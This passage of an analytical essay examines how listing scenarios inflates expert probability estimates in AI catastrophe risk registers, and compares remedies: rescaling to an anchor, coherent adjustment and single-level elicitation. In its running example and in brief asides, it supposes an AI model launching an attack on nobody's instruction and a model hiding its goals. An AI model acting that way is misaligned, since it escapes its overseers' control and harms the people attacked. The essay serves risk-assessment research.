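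A person's answers to earlier questions can also influence later ones. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) adds two more terms to the mixture to account for this. An assessor who works down a risk register in order may be prone to the same influence.

Brenner and Koehler also found that when people lump alternatives together as "anything else", they discount some more heavily than others, and the discount depends on which scenario they are comparing the alternatives with. The estimates for two scenarios on the same list can therefore be inflated by different amounts, and no single scaling factor or value of *a* would correct both.

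### Finding the nearest coherent estimates

Normalization treats the anchor as certainly right and the list as the only thing at fault. A more even-handed approach counts the anchor as one more fallible estimate and changes everything as little as possible. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, call a set of estimates coherent if some single probability distribution could produce all of them. Their method looks for the coherent set closest to what the assessors said:

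1. Collect every estimate, including the one for the whole, and average any repeated estimates of the same event.
2. Sort the estimates into small groups that logic ties together, such as an event and its opposite, or "A and B" with A and with B.
3. In one group, find the coherent numbers that minimize the sum of the squared changes, and put them in place of the old ones.
4. Do the same for the next group, using the updated numbers, and keep going round until they settle.

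The running example needs only one group, because the only rule is that the four parts must add up to the whole. The parts sum to 2.8% and the whole is 2%, so the gap of 0.8 points is split equally among five numbers. Each part falls by 0.16 points and the whole rises by 0.16, which gives parts of 0.84%, 0.64%, 0.44% and 0.24% and a total of 2.16%. With eight scenarios, nine numbers share a gap of 1.7 points, and the total is 2.19%. Going from four scenarios to eight therefore raises the total by only 0.03 points, compared with 0.9 before the adjustment.

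The total depends on the weight given to each estimate, so someone has to judge how reliable the assessors' estimate of the whole is. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang et al., 2011) addresses the problem that some forecasts deserve more trust than others. If the estimate of the whole counts for only a tenth as much as each part, the total for the four scenarios is 2.57% instead of 2.16%. If it counts for infinitely more, the total stays at 2%.

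The corrected estimates also depend on how closeness is measured. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, proves that for a partition, minimizing squared changes adds the same amount to every estimate. Minimizing another standard measure, the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence, multiplies every estimate by the same factor, which is ordinary normalization. In his example, a flu expert gives 50% to a pandemic in a certain year and 10% to no pandemic. Minimizing squared changes corrects these estimates to 70% and 30%, while normalization corrects them to 83% and 17%. For the four attacks plus "no attack" at 98%, the total risk would be 2.16% with squared changes and 2.78% with normalization.

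Pettigrew shows that minimizing squared changes is compatible with taking ordinary averages of several experts' estimates, because correcting each expert's estimates and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then correcting. Multiplying all estimates by the same factor is compatible with geometric averages in the same way. This helps an analyst stay consistent, but it doesn't establish which pair suits rare catastrophes. Subtracting equal amounts reduces small estimates by a larger proportion, and a line that started at 0.1% would drop to zero.

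Predd and colleagues prove that correcting a set of forecasts with the method based on squared changes never worsens its Brier score, which is based on the forecasts' squared errors, whatever happens. They also tested the method on five collections of forecasts about shares, the economy, basketball games and Houston house prices and pollution, from groups of 17 to 47 people. Making each person's forecasts coherent improved the average score in all five, for instance from 0.309 to 0.273 for the share forecasts, where lower is better. The theorem guarantees some improvement, so these scores only add how large it was. The more informative result is that the corrected forecasts also separated true events from false ones better, which the theorem does not guarantee.

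For rare hazards, though, the guaranteed improvement is very small. If no attack happens, correcting the four-scenario list lowers its summed squared error from 0.000616 to 0.000603. The guarantee also applies only to the set of estimates as a whole, so the estimate of total risk, on which the release decision depends, can still get worse.

A more practical benefit is that experts can leave some estimates blank. The later paper, *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts*, presents this as a main advantage over simple averaging, which needs every expert to answer every question. A security engineer could estimate the chance of theft and leave the estimates about deceptive models to someone who studies them.

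### When the anchor is too low

An obvious objection to rescaling is that the sum of the scenario estimates may be closer to the truth than the original total. The assessors gave 2% before they had seen any list, and they may have forgotten about state-backed groups. If so, rescaling to 2% would lower the estimate for every scenario because of that one omission.

The best approach is to have the assessors estimate the total again after they have worked through the list, then rescale the scenario estimates to that new total. For Hill's search planners, this would mean scaling down the estimates for the five ways of leaving the search area so that they sum to 22% instead of 72%.

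A company can also report the anchor and the sum as a range. With four scenarios, the range is 2% to 2.8%, which is below the 3% limit. With eight, the range is 2% to 3.7%, which crosses the limit, so the company would have to explain why it believes the lower end before relying on it. It shouldn't use normalization to avoid giving that explanation.

Setting the fixed total too low does less harm to priorities. Doubling the total doubles every scenario's estimate, so the scenarios keep the same ranking and the same shares of the safety budget.

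### New facts on a finer list

Rescaling can also erase what a finer list was meant to reveal. The assessor who remembered the hospitals' old software had good reason to raise criminal groups from 1.0% to 1.5%, which brings the sum of the four lines to 3.3%. Scaling them to 2% gives criminal groups 0.91%, up from 0.71%, but cuts the model acting alone from 0.29% to 0.24%. The total risk stays at 2%, and the estimate for the model acting alone falls even though the hospitals' old software is no reason to lower it.

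Holding the total fixed is a mistake when the assessor has learned something that should change it. The assessor can hold the scaling factor fixed instead. Before the discovery, that factor was 2 / 2.8, or 0.71. Applying it to the new list gives criminal groups 1.07% and leaves the other three scaled estimates unchanged, for a total of 2.36%. This works if the assessor can tell new facts from changes in how the list is formatted, and if the new estimate is inflated by about as much as the old ones were. Brenner and Koehler's results make the second condition doubtful.

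The same goes for a scenario that the original question never covered. If the 2% referred only to attacks from outside the company and the longer list adds sabotage by employees, the assessors need a new anchor. Fitting the new scenario under the old total would lower the estimates for all the others only because the assessors had found another danger.

### Choosing a convenient anchor

With a fixed total, the release decision depends only on that total. If a developer has a 3% limit and anchors its total at 2%, it will pass however alarming the scenarios it lists. It could also try several questions, base rates and weights, and publish the combination that gave the lowest total.

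Without an anchor, the developer can lower the total by merging scenarios on the list, and a reader may never notice. An anchor is at least a single visible claim that outsiders can dispute. To make it harder to choose a convenient anchor, the developer could have people outside the project set it before anyone writes the list, and publish their reasoning and any later changes to it.

It should also publish the sum before rescaling. In the running example, the sum is 1.4 times the anchor with four scenarios and 1.85 times with eight. A ratio that kept growing as scenarios were added would suggest inflation, and one that stayed high even for a short list would give a reviewer reason to suspect the anchor.

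## Eliciting every estimate at a single level of detail

Unlike normalization, which corrects a list after the assessors have filled it in, single-level elicitation controls the questions they answer. The analyst picks one level of detail and asks for every probability at that level.

The eight-line list in the running example breaks that rule, because it divides criminal and state-backed groups by sector and leaves the other two scenarios whole. The assessors could go back to four lines, or they could divide every scenario by sector and have twelve. Suppose division inflates the estimates for "any other person" and for the model acting alone by half, as it did for the two kinds of group. Adding the sectors back together gives:

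| Who causes the first attack | Four lines | Eight lines, mixed levels | Twelve lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 1.0% (36% of the sum) | 1.5% (41%) | 1.5% (36%) |
| State-backed group | 0.8% (29%) | 1.2% (32%) | 1.2% (29%) |
| Any other person | 0.6% (21%) | 0.6% (16%) | 0.9% (21%) |
| The model, on nobody's instruction | 0.4% (14%) | 0.4% (11%) | 0.6% (14%) |
| Sum | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.2% |

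Eliciting every estimate at one level of detail makes the estimates comparable. Each scenario has the same share of the risk with four lines as with twelve, so a safety budget would no longer shift because a colleague wanted more detail about hospitals. Normalization couldn't prevent that shift. But the total still depends on which level the analyst chose. It is below a 3% limit with four lines and well above it with twelve.

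The shares match exactly only because the invented assessors divided every scenario into three and inflated each by the same factor. Real assessors would be less consistent. *Effects of decomposition level on the intrarater reliability of multiattribute alternative evaluation* notes that when people rate options by scoring their attributes, how finely those attributes are divided can also change the ratings considerably.

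### One question, one list, or both

In the simplest version, assessors estimate only the probability of the top event. In the running example, they estimate 2%, with no list to distort the answer. The wording of the question can still distort it, as it did in the question about the hottest Sunday, and nothing reminds the assessors of routes they have forgotten. The company also can't tell from a single number which safeguard to improve.

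Another version asks about every scenario at one middle level of detail. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks this way. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Assuming organizations took no new measures, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe within five years was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

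These figures don't determine a total. The experts put the risk from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least that high. They put even the least likely of the 24 risks above 5%, and if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 89% or more. Adding the estimates gives more than 210%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". A third category, "competitive dynamics", covers developers racing each other, which looks more like a common cause of the other risks than a separate risk.

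The answer scale may have influenced the estimates too. Experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, so an equal share for the catastrophic level would be 20%. For four of the five most severe risks, that level got between 16.6% and 21.5%. Partition dependence would pull answers toward 20%, though the match could be a coincidence. Giving half the experts a scale with more levels below "catastrophic" would have tested this.

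An analyst can also ask for both the whole and the parts and make the experts reconcile the difference, but the experts may simply average the two. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) cites an experiment in which people who had estimated a quantity by two methods tended to settle on something in between. Averaging an estimate of 2% for the whole with a total of 2.8% for the parts gives 2.4%, and averaging it with a total of 4.2% gives 3.1%. This removes only half of the list's effect, and the twelve-line version still exceeds the 3% limit. It is better to make the experts give a reason for every change.

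*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research group GovAI, works at two levels, modeling attackers' capability, willingness and the damage they would do, and also surveying cybersecurity experts and forecasters about the outcome. The respondents' median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they were asked to suppose that AI had made a particularly dangerous kind of software exploit widely available. The study draws on both the model and the survey to conclude that the extra damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. Showing an estimate from each level side by side would help with a release decision, because a large gap between them would be a reason not to rely on either.

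### Choosing the level

Assessors should work at a level of detail where data exist, as SaferAI does when it doesn't divide a step of an attack into smaller steps. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop doubted whether the available data justify very detailed models, since fine detail can give "a false sense of accuracy".

The level of detail should also separate hazards that call for different safeguards. Banning suspicious accounts hinders criminals but does nothing about a model acting on its own, so an AI developer benefits from dividing attacks by who carries them out. Dividing them by sector is much less useful to the developer, because the same refusals and monitoring apply whether the target is a hospital or a bank. A health regulator would reasonably divide them by sector instead.

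Lines should be of comparable breadth, too. If one line covers all hacking by states and another covers a single odd technique, the tendency to assign equal shares shifts probability from the broad line to the narrow one. The residual category always violates this condition, so the analyst should be especially suspicious of its estimate.

The level of detail that suits the data may not suit the safeguards, for instance if the data describe whole industries while the safeguards act on single techniques. Jackson and colleagues suggest that different decisions may need different models. A company could then use a broad question to decide whether risk exceeds its limit and a more detailed list of scenarios to choose safeguards.

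The analyst should fix the level of detail, whichever it is, before seeing any estimates. In the running example, the total is 2% with one question, 2.8% with four lines and 4.2% with twelve, so an analyst who picks the level afterwards can pick the total. This is harder to do with categories that somebody else has written. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends established taxonomies of attackers, targets and methods so that others can replicate the work. For cyberattacks, the analyst can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. According to Jackson and colleagues, nothing equivalent exists for biological weapons or loss of control, where a developer would have to write its own categories and could more easily choose convenient ones.

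### Whether dividing a question improves the answer

The case for a broad level would be weak if detailed questions reliably gave better estimates. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly split 151 students into two groups. One group estimated quantities directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The other estimated components, such as the share of people who smoked and how many cigarettes each smoked, which the researchers then combined. The three colleagues who divided the questions into components did not know the answers, so they couldn't choose components that would produce accurate estimates.

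Dividing the question made the answers significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. Across all the classes, 64% of the direct answers about tobacco were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers to the divided question. Answers improved most where the students knew least, and hardly improved for the number of American families, which the students could already guess fairly well.

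Later results were less favorable to dividing a question into components. MacGregor and Armstrong gave ten problems to 280 people. Dividing the question reduced the error for five of the six very large numbers but increased it for three of the four smaller ones. For yearly car accidents, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of less than two. For yearly immigrants from Argentina, it rose from a factor of five to a factor of 47. People disagreed about each component of the immigration problem as much as about the number of immigrants itself, so dividing it added sources of error.

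The risk of an AI catastrophe is a very small and uncertain number, and MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate such numbers, which is a reason to divide the estimate into components. But the components, such as the chance that a model hides its goals, may be just as hard to estimate as the whole. MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, advises dividing a question only when people can estimate the components more accurately or more confidently than the target. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, though. In the 1994 experiment, people who answered directly expected 39% of their estimates to be within a tenth of the true value, but only 11% were. People who estimated components expected 33% to be that close, but only 9% were.

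These experiments also multiplied the component estimates, whereas a list of scenarios adds them. If all the estimates are off by the same factor, multiplying them compounds the error, while adding them leaves the total off by that same factor.

Listing more scenarios reduces random error in the total. Suppose four scenarios each have a true probability of 0.5%, and each estimate is typically wrong by half, or 0.25 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel, and the sum of 2% is typically wrong by 0.25 × √4 = 0.5 points, or a quarter. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is about 40%. If the errors always move together, it is 50%, the same as for a single estimate. Subadditivity raises every estimate, so the errors it causes don't cancel, and a longer list can produce a steadier total that is further from the truth.

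Some ways of dividing a question are less prone to inflation. In conditioned assessment, people judge the chance of an event if some related condition holds and again if it doesn't, then weight the two answers by the chance of the condition. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone publishes a way to switch off the model's refusals. The assessors put the chance of a billion-dollar attack at 11% if that happens and 1% if it doesn't. The total is

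0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.

Because the weights must add up to one, the total is an average and cannot exceed 11%, however many conditions the analyst adds. Assessors can still inflate the total through the weights. If they split publication into two routes and give each 6%, the chance of publication becomes 12% and the total becomes 2.2%, a much smaller increase than the one from listing more attackers.

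*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) tested this method on graduate business students with 32 general-knowledge questions. Their conditioned answers were more accurate than their direct ones and more consistent when they repeated the questionnaire. The study attributes this partly to random errors cancelling out and partly to fewer overly extreme answers. The result is encouraging, but people can reason about general knowledge in ways that may not carry over to disasters that have never happened.

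Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps is a popular way to estimate the probability of a chain of events. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, looked for tests of whether this improves forecasts of yes-or-no events and concluded that the evidence is weak both for and against it. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which found that researchers had seldom compared forecasts made this way with direct forecasts from a control group. The review adds that dividing a question can reduce accuracy when the components are less familiar than the whole, or when there are so many that the forecaster tires. Both problems seem likely for someone filling in a forty-line register.

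### Asking about the outcome or about the steps

This disagreement also exists in AI risk assessment. In SaferAI's method, experts estimate the probability of narrow steps, such as a given type of attacker getting into a given type of network with help from a model that can solve certain benchmark tasks. On the forum LessWrong, a critic named Fabien guessed that SaferAI would get better estimates by describing the new model to cybersecurity experts and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year.

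The critic's main argument was that experts can account for things the calculation leaves out. They may know far more about a model than its benchmark scores, which the critic considers weak evidence of Claude Mythos Preview's likely impact. The steps also interact. If an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will try it, and firms that lose enough money will improve their defenses. Multiplying a fixed number of attackers by a fixed success rate misses both effects.

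Jakub Krys, a researcher at SaferAI, replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed more readily on the answers. Someone who answers a broad question has to imagine the details, and two experts may imagine different attacks. If they give different numbers, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or have answered different questions. Krys also argued that the model shows where the risk comes from, which a single number doesn't.

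The critic argued that if experts agree about every step and still disagree about the damage, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. SaferAI decided how to combine the steps itself, so the critic thought its method would hide the most important uncertainty instead of reducing it. This is a strong objection, although Krys's point about experts imagining different attacks explains some of the disagreement.

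Krys also cited older research favoring detailed questions, including the 1996 experiment on business students, but conceded that it might not apply to this kind of model. Krys was also unsure whether the gain from narrower questions remains after the answers are combined. The calculation that combines them treats them as independent, as most current risk models do.

The critic's argument is stronger for estimating the total when the steps interact strongly and the experts know the AI model well. Krys's is stronger for choosing safeguards, because a company can't tell from "$2 billion a year" whether to spend money defending against phishing or stolen passwords. An expert answering the direct question *can* allow for better defenses, but a reviewer can't check whether the expert did, and the critic doesn't address this problem. Krys said that SaferAI would like to ask both kinds of question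 and use the broad answers to correct the detailed model, but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

### Comparing the two remedies

Rescaling and single-level elicitation have nearly opposite strengths:

| Test | Rescaling to a fixed total | One middle level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the list on the total | None, if the anchor came first | 2.8% with four lines, 4.2% with twelve |
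| Effect of the list on the shares | Remains if only some lines are divided | Much smaller |
| A scenario is missing | Total stays the same | Total falls |
| Choosing safeguards | As good as the original list | Good, if the lines match the safeguards |
| Easiest manipulation | Picking a low anchor | Picking a level with few lines |
| Cost | A few minutes, plus the anchor | New questions wherever the list mixes levels |

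If the assessors forget that the model might act on its own, the sum of the scenarios drops from 2.8% to 2.4%. Rescaling keeps the total at 2% but spreads the missing scenario's share across the others, so the estimate for criminal groups rises from 0.71% to 0.83%. The total is still sound if whoever set the anchor considered models acting on their own. The safety budget is wrong either way, because it allocates nothing to the missing scenario. Asking experts directly about the top event gives some protection against omission, because they can allow for routes they couldn't name, but only if they think to do so.

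An outsider can spot a low anchor more easily than a manipulative choice of detail level, because the choice looks like a matter of presentation and a developer can defend almost any level as natural. A regulator could deal with this by prescribing the categories, but developers would then have less reason to look for hazards outside them.

The difference in cost can be large. SaferAI spent about $10,000 and eight weeks eliciting one scenario from human experts. At that rate, twelve would cost about $120,000, although each SaferAI scenario contains many more questions than one line of a register. A company that already has a register with mixed levels of detail can save money by merging its finer lines and asking experts again only about the merged ones. Adding up the old estimates instead would keep the inflation.

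### A combined procedure

The remedies work better together, with the total coming from a question about the whole hazard and the shares from a list at one level:

1. People outside the project write down the top event, the period it covers and the company's limit. They choose the level of detail, write the list and publish all of this before anyone gives a number.
2. They divide the experts into two groups at random and give both the same evidence. The "whole" group estimates the chance of the top event. The "parts" group estimates every scenario on the list. Neither group sees the other's questions.
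3. The analyst corrects the parts group's estimates for any shared causes and works out the total that each expert's answers imply.
4. The analyst reports the median total from each group and the ratio between them. This is the refinement test. Apart from chance, any gap comes from the division, through either learning or inflation.
5. The parts group writes down any facts that the list brought to mind. The whole group reads those facts, without the list or the estimates, and judges the top event again.
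6. The whole group's revised estimate becomes the total, and the parts group's shares divide it among the scenarios. The company publishes the original estimate, the revised one and the sum.

In the running example, the groups would start at 2% and 2.8%, a ratio of 1.4. Suppose the 2% group moves to 2.2% after reading about the hospitals' old software. Learning about the software then seems to explain 0.2 points of the gap, and 0.6 remain unexplained. Criminal groups account for 36% of the 2.2%, or about 0.79%, and the model acting alone accounts for 0.31%. The company can release the model under a 3% limit whichever estimate is right, but under a 2.5% limit it needs a good reason to trust the lower one.

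The test needs many more experts than most assessments use. If two-thirds of experts' estimates fall within a factor of three of the median, the usual statistical formula gives about 170 experts in each group to detect a ratio of 1.4 four times out of five, and about 50 to detect a ratio of 1.85. Saeri and colleagues' panel of 272 would be almost large enough to detect the smaller ratio, but SaferAI's nine cybersecurity experts would be far too few for either.

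A company could get around this by pooling hazards. If 17 experts each judged 20 hazards, ten of them whole and ten in parts, they would supply 170 answers of each kind. Each expert's two sets of answers could be compared with each other, so a habitual pessimist wouldn't distort the result. This would measure the average inflation across the 20 hazards, but the ratio for any one of them would stay uncertain.

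To find out which group is closer to the truth, the experts would need to answer the same two kinds of question about events whose outcomes will soon be known. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* estimates that four forecasters, spending 20 minutes on each question, could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. It proposes testing chains of steps, but the same design would work for lists of causes, such as the causes of airline crashes or cloud outages. The results would be only a rough guide to which group to believe about an AI catastrophe.
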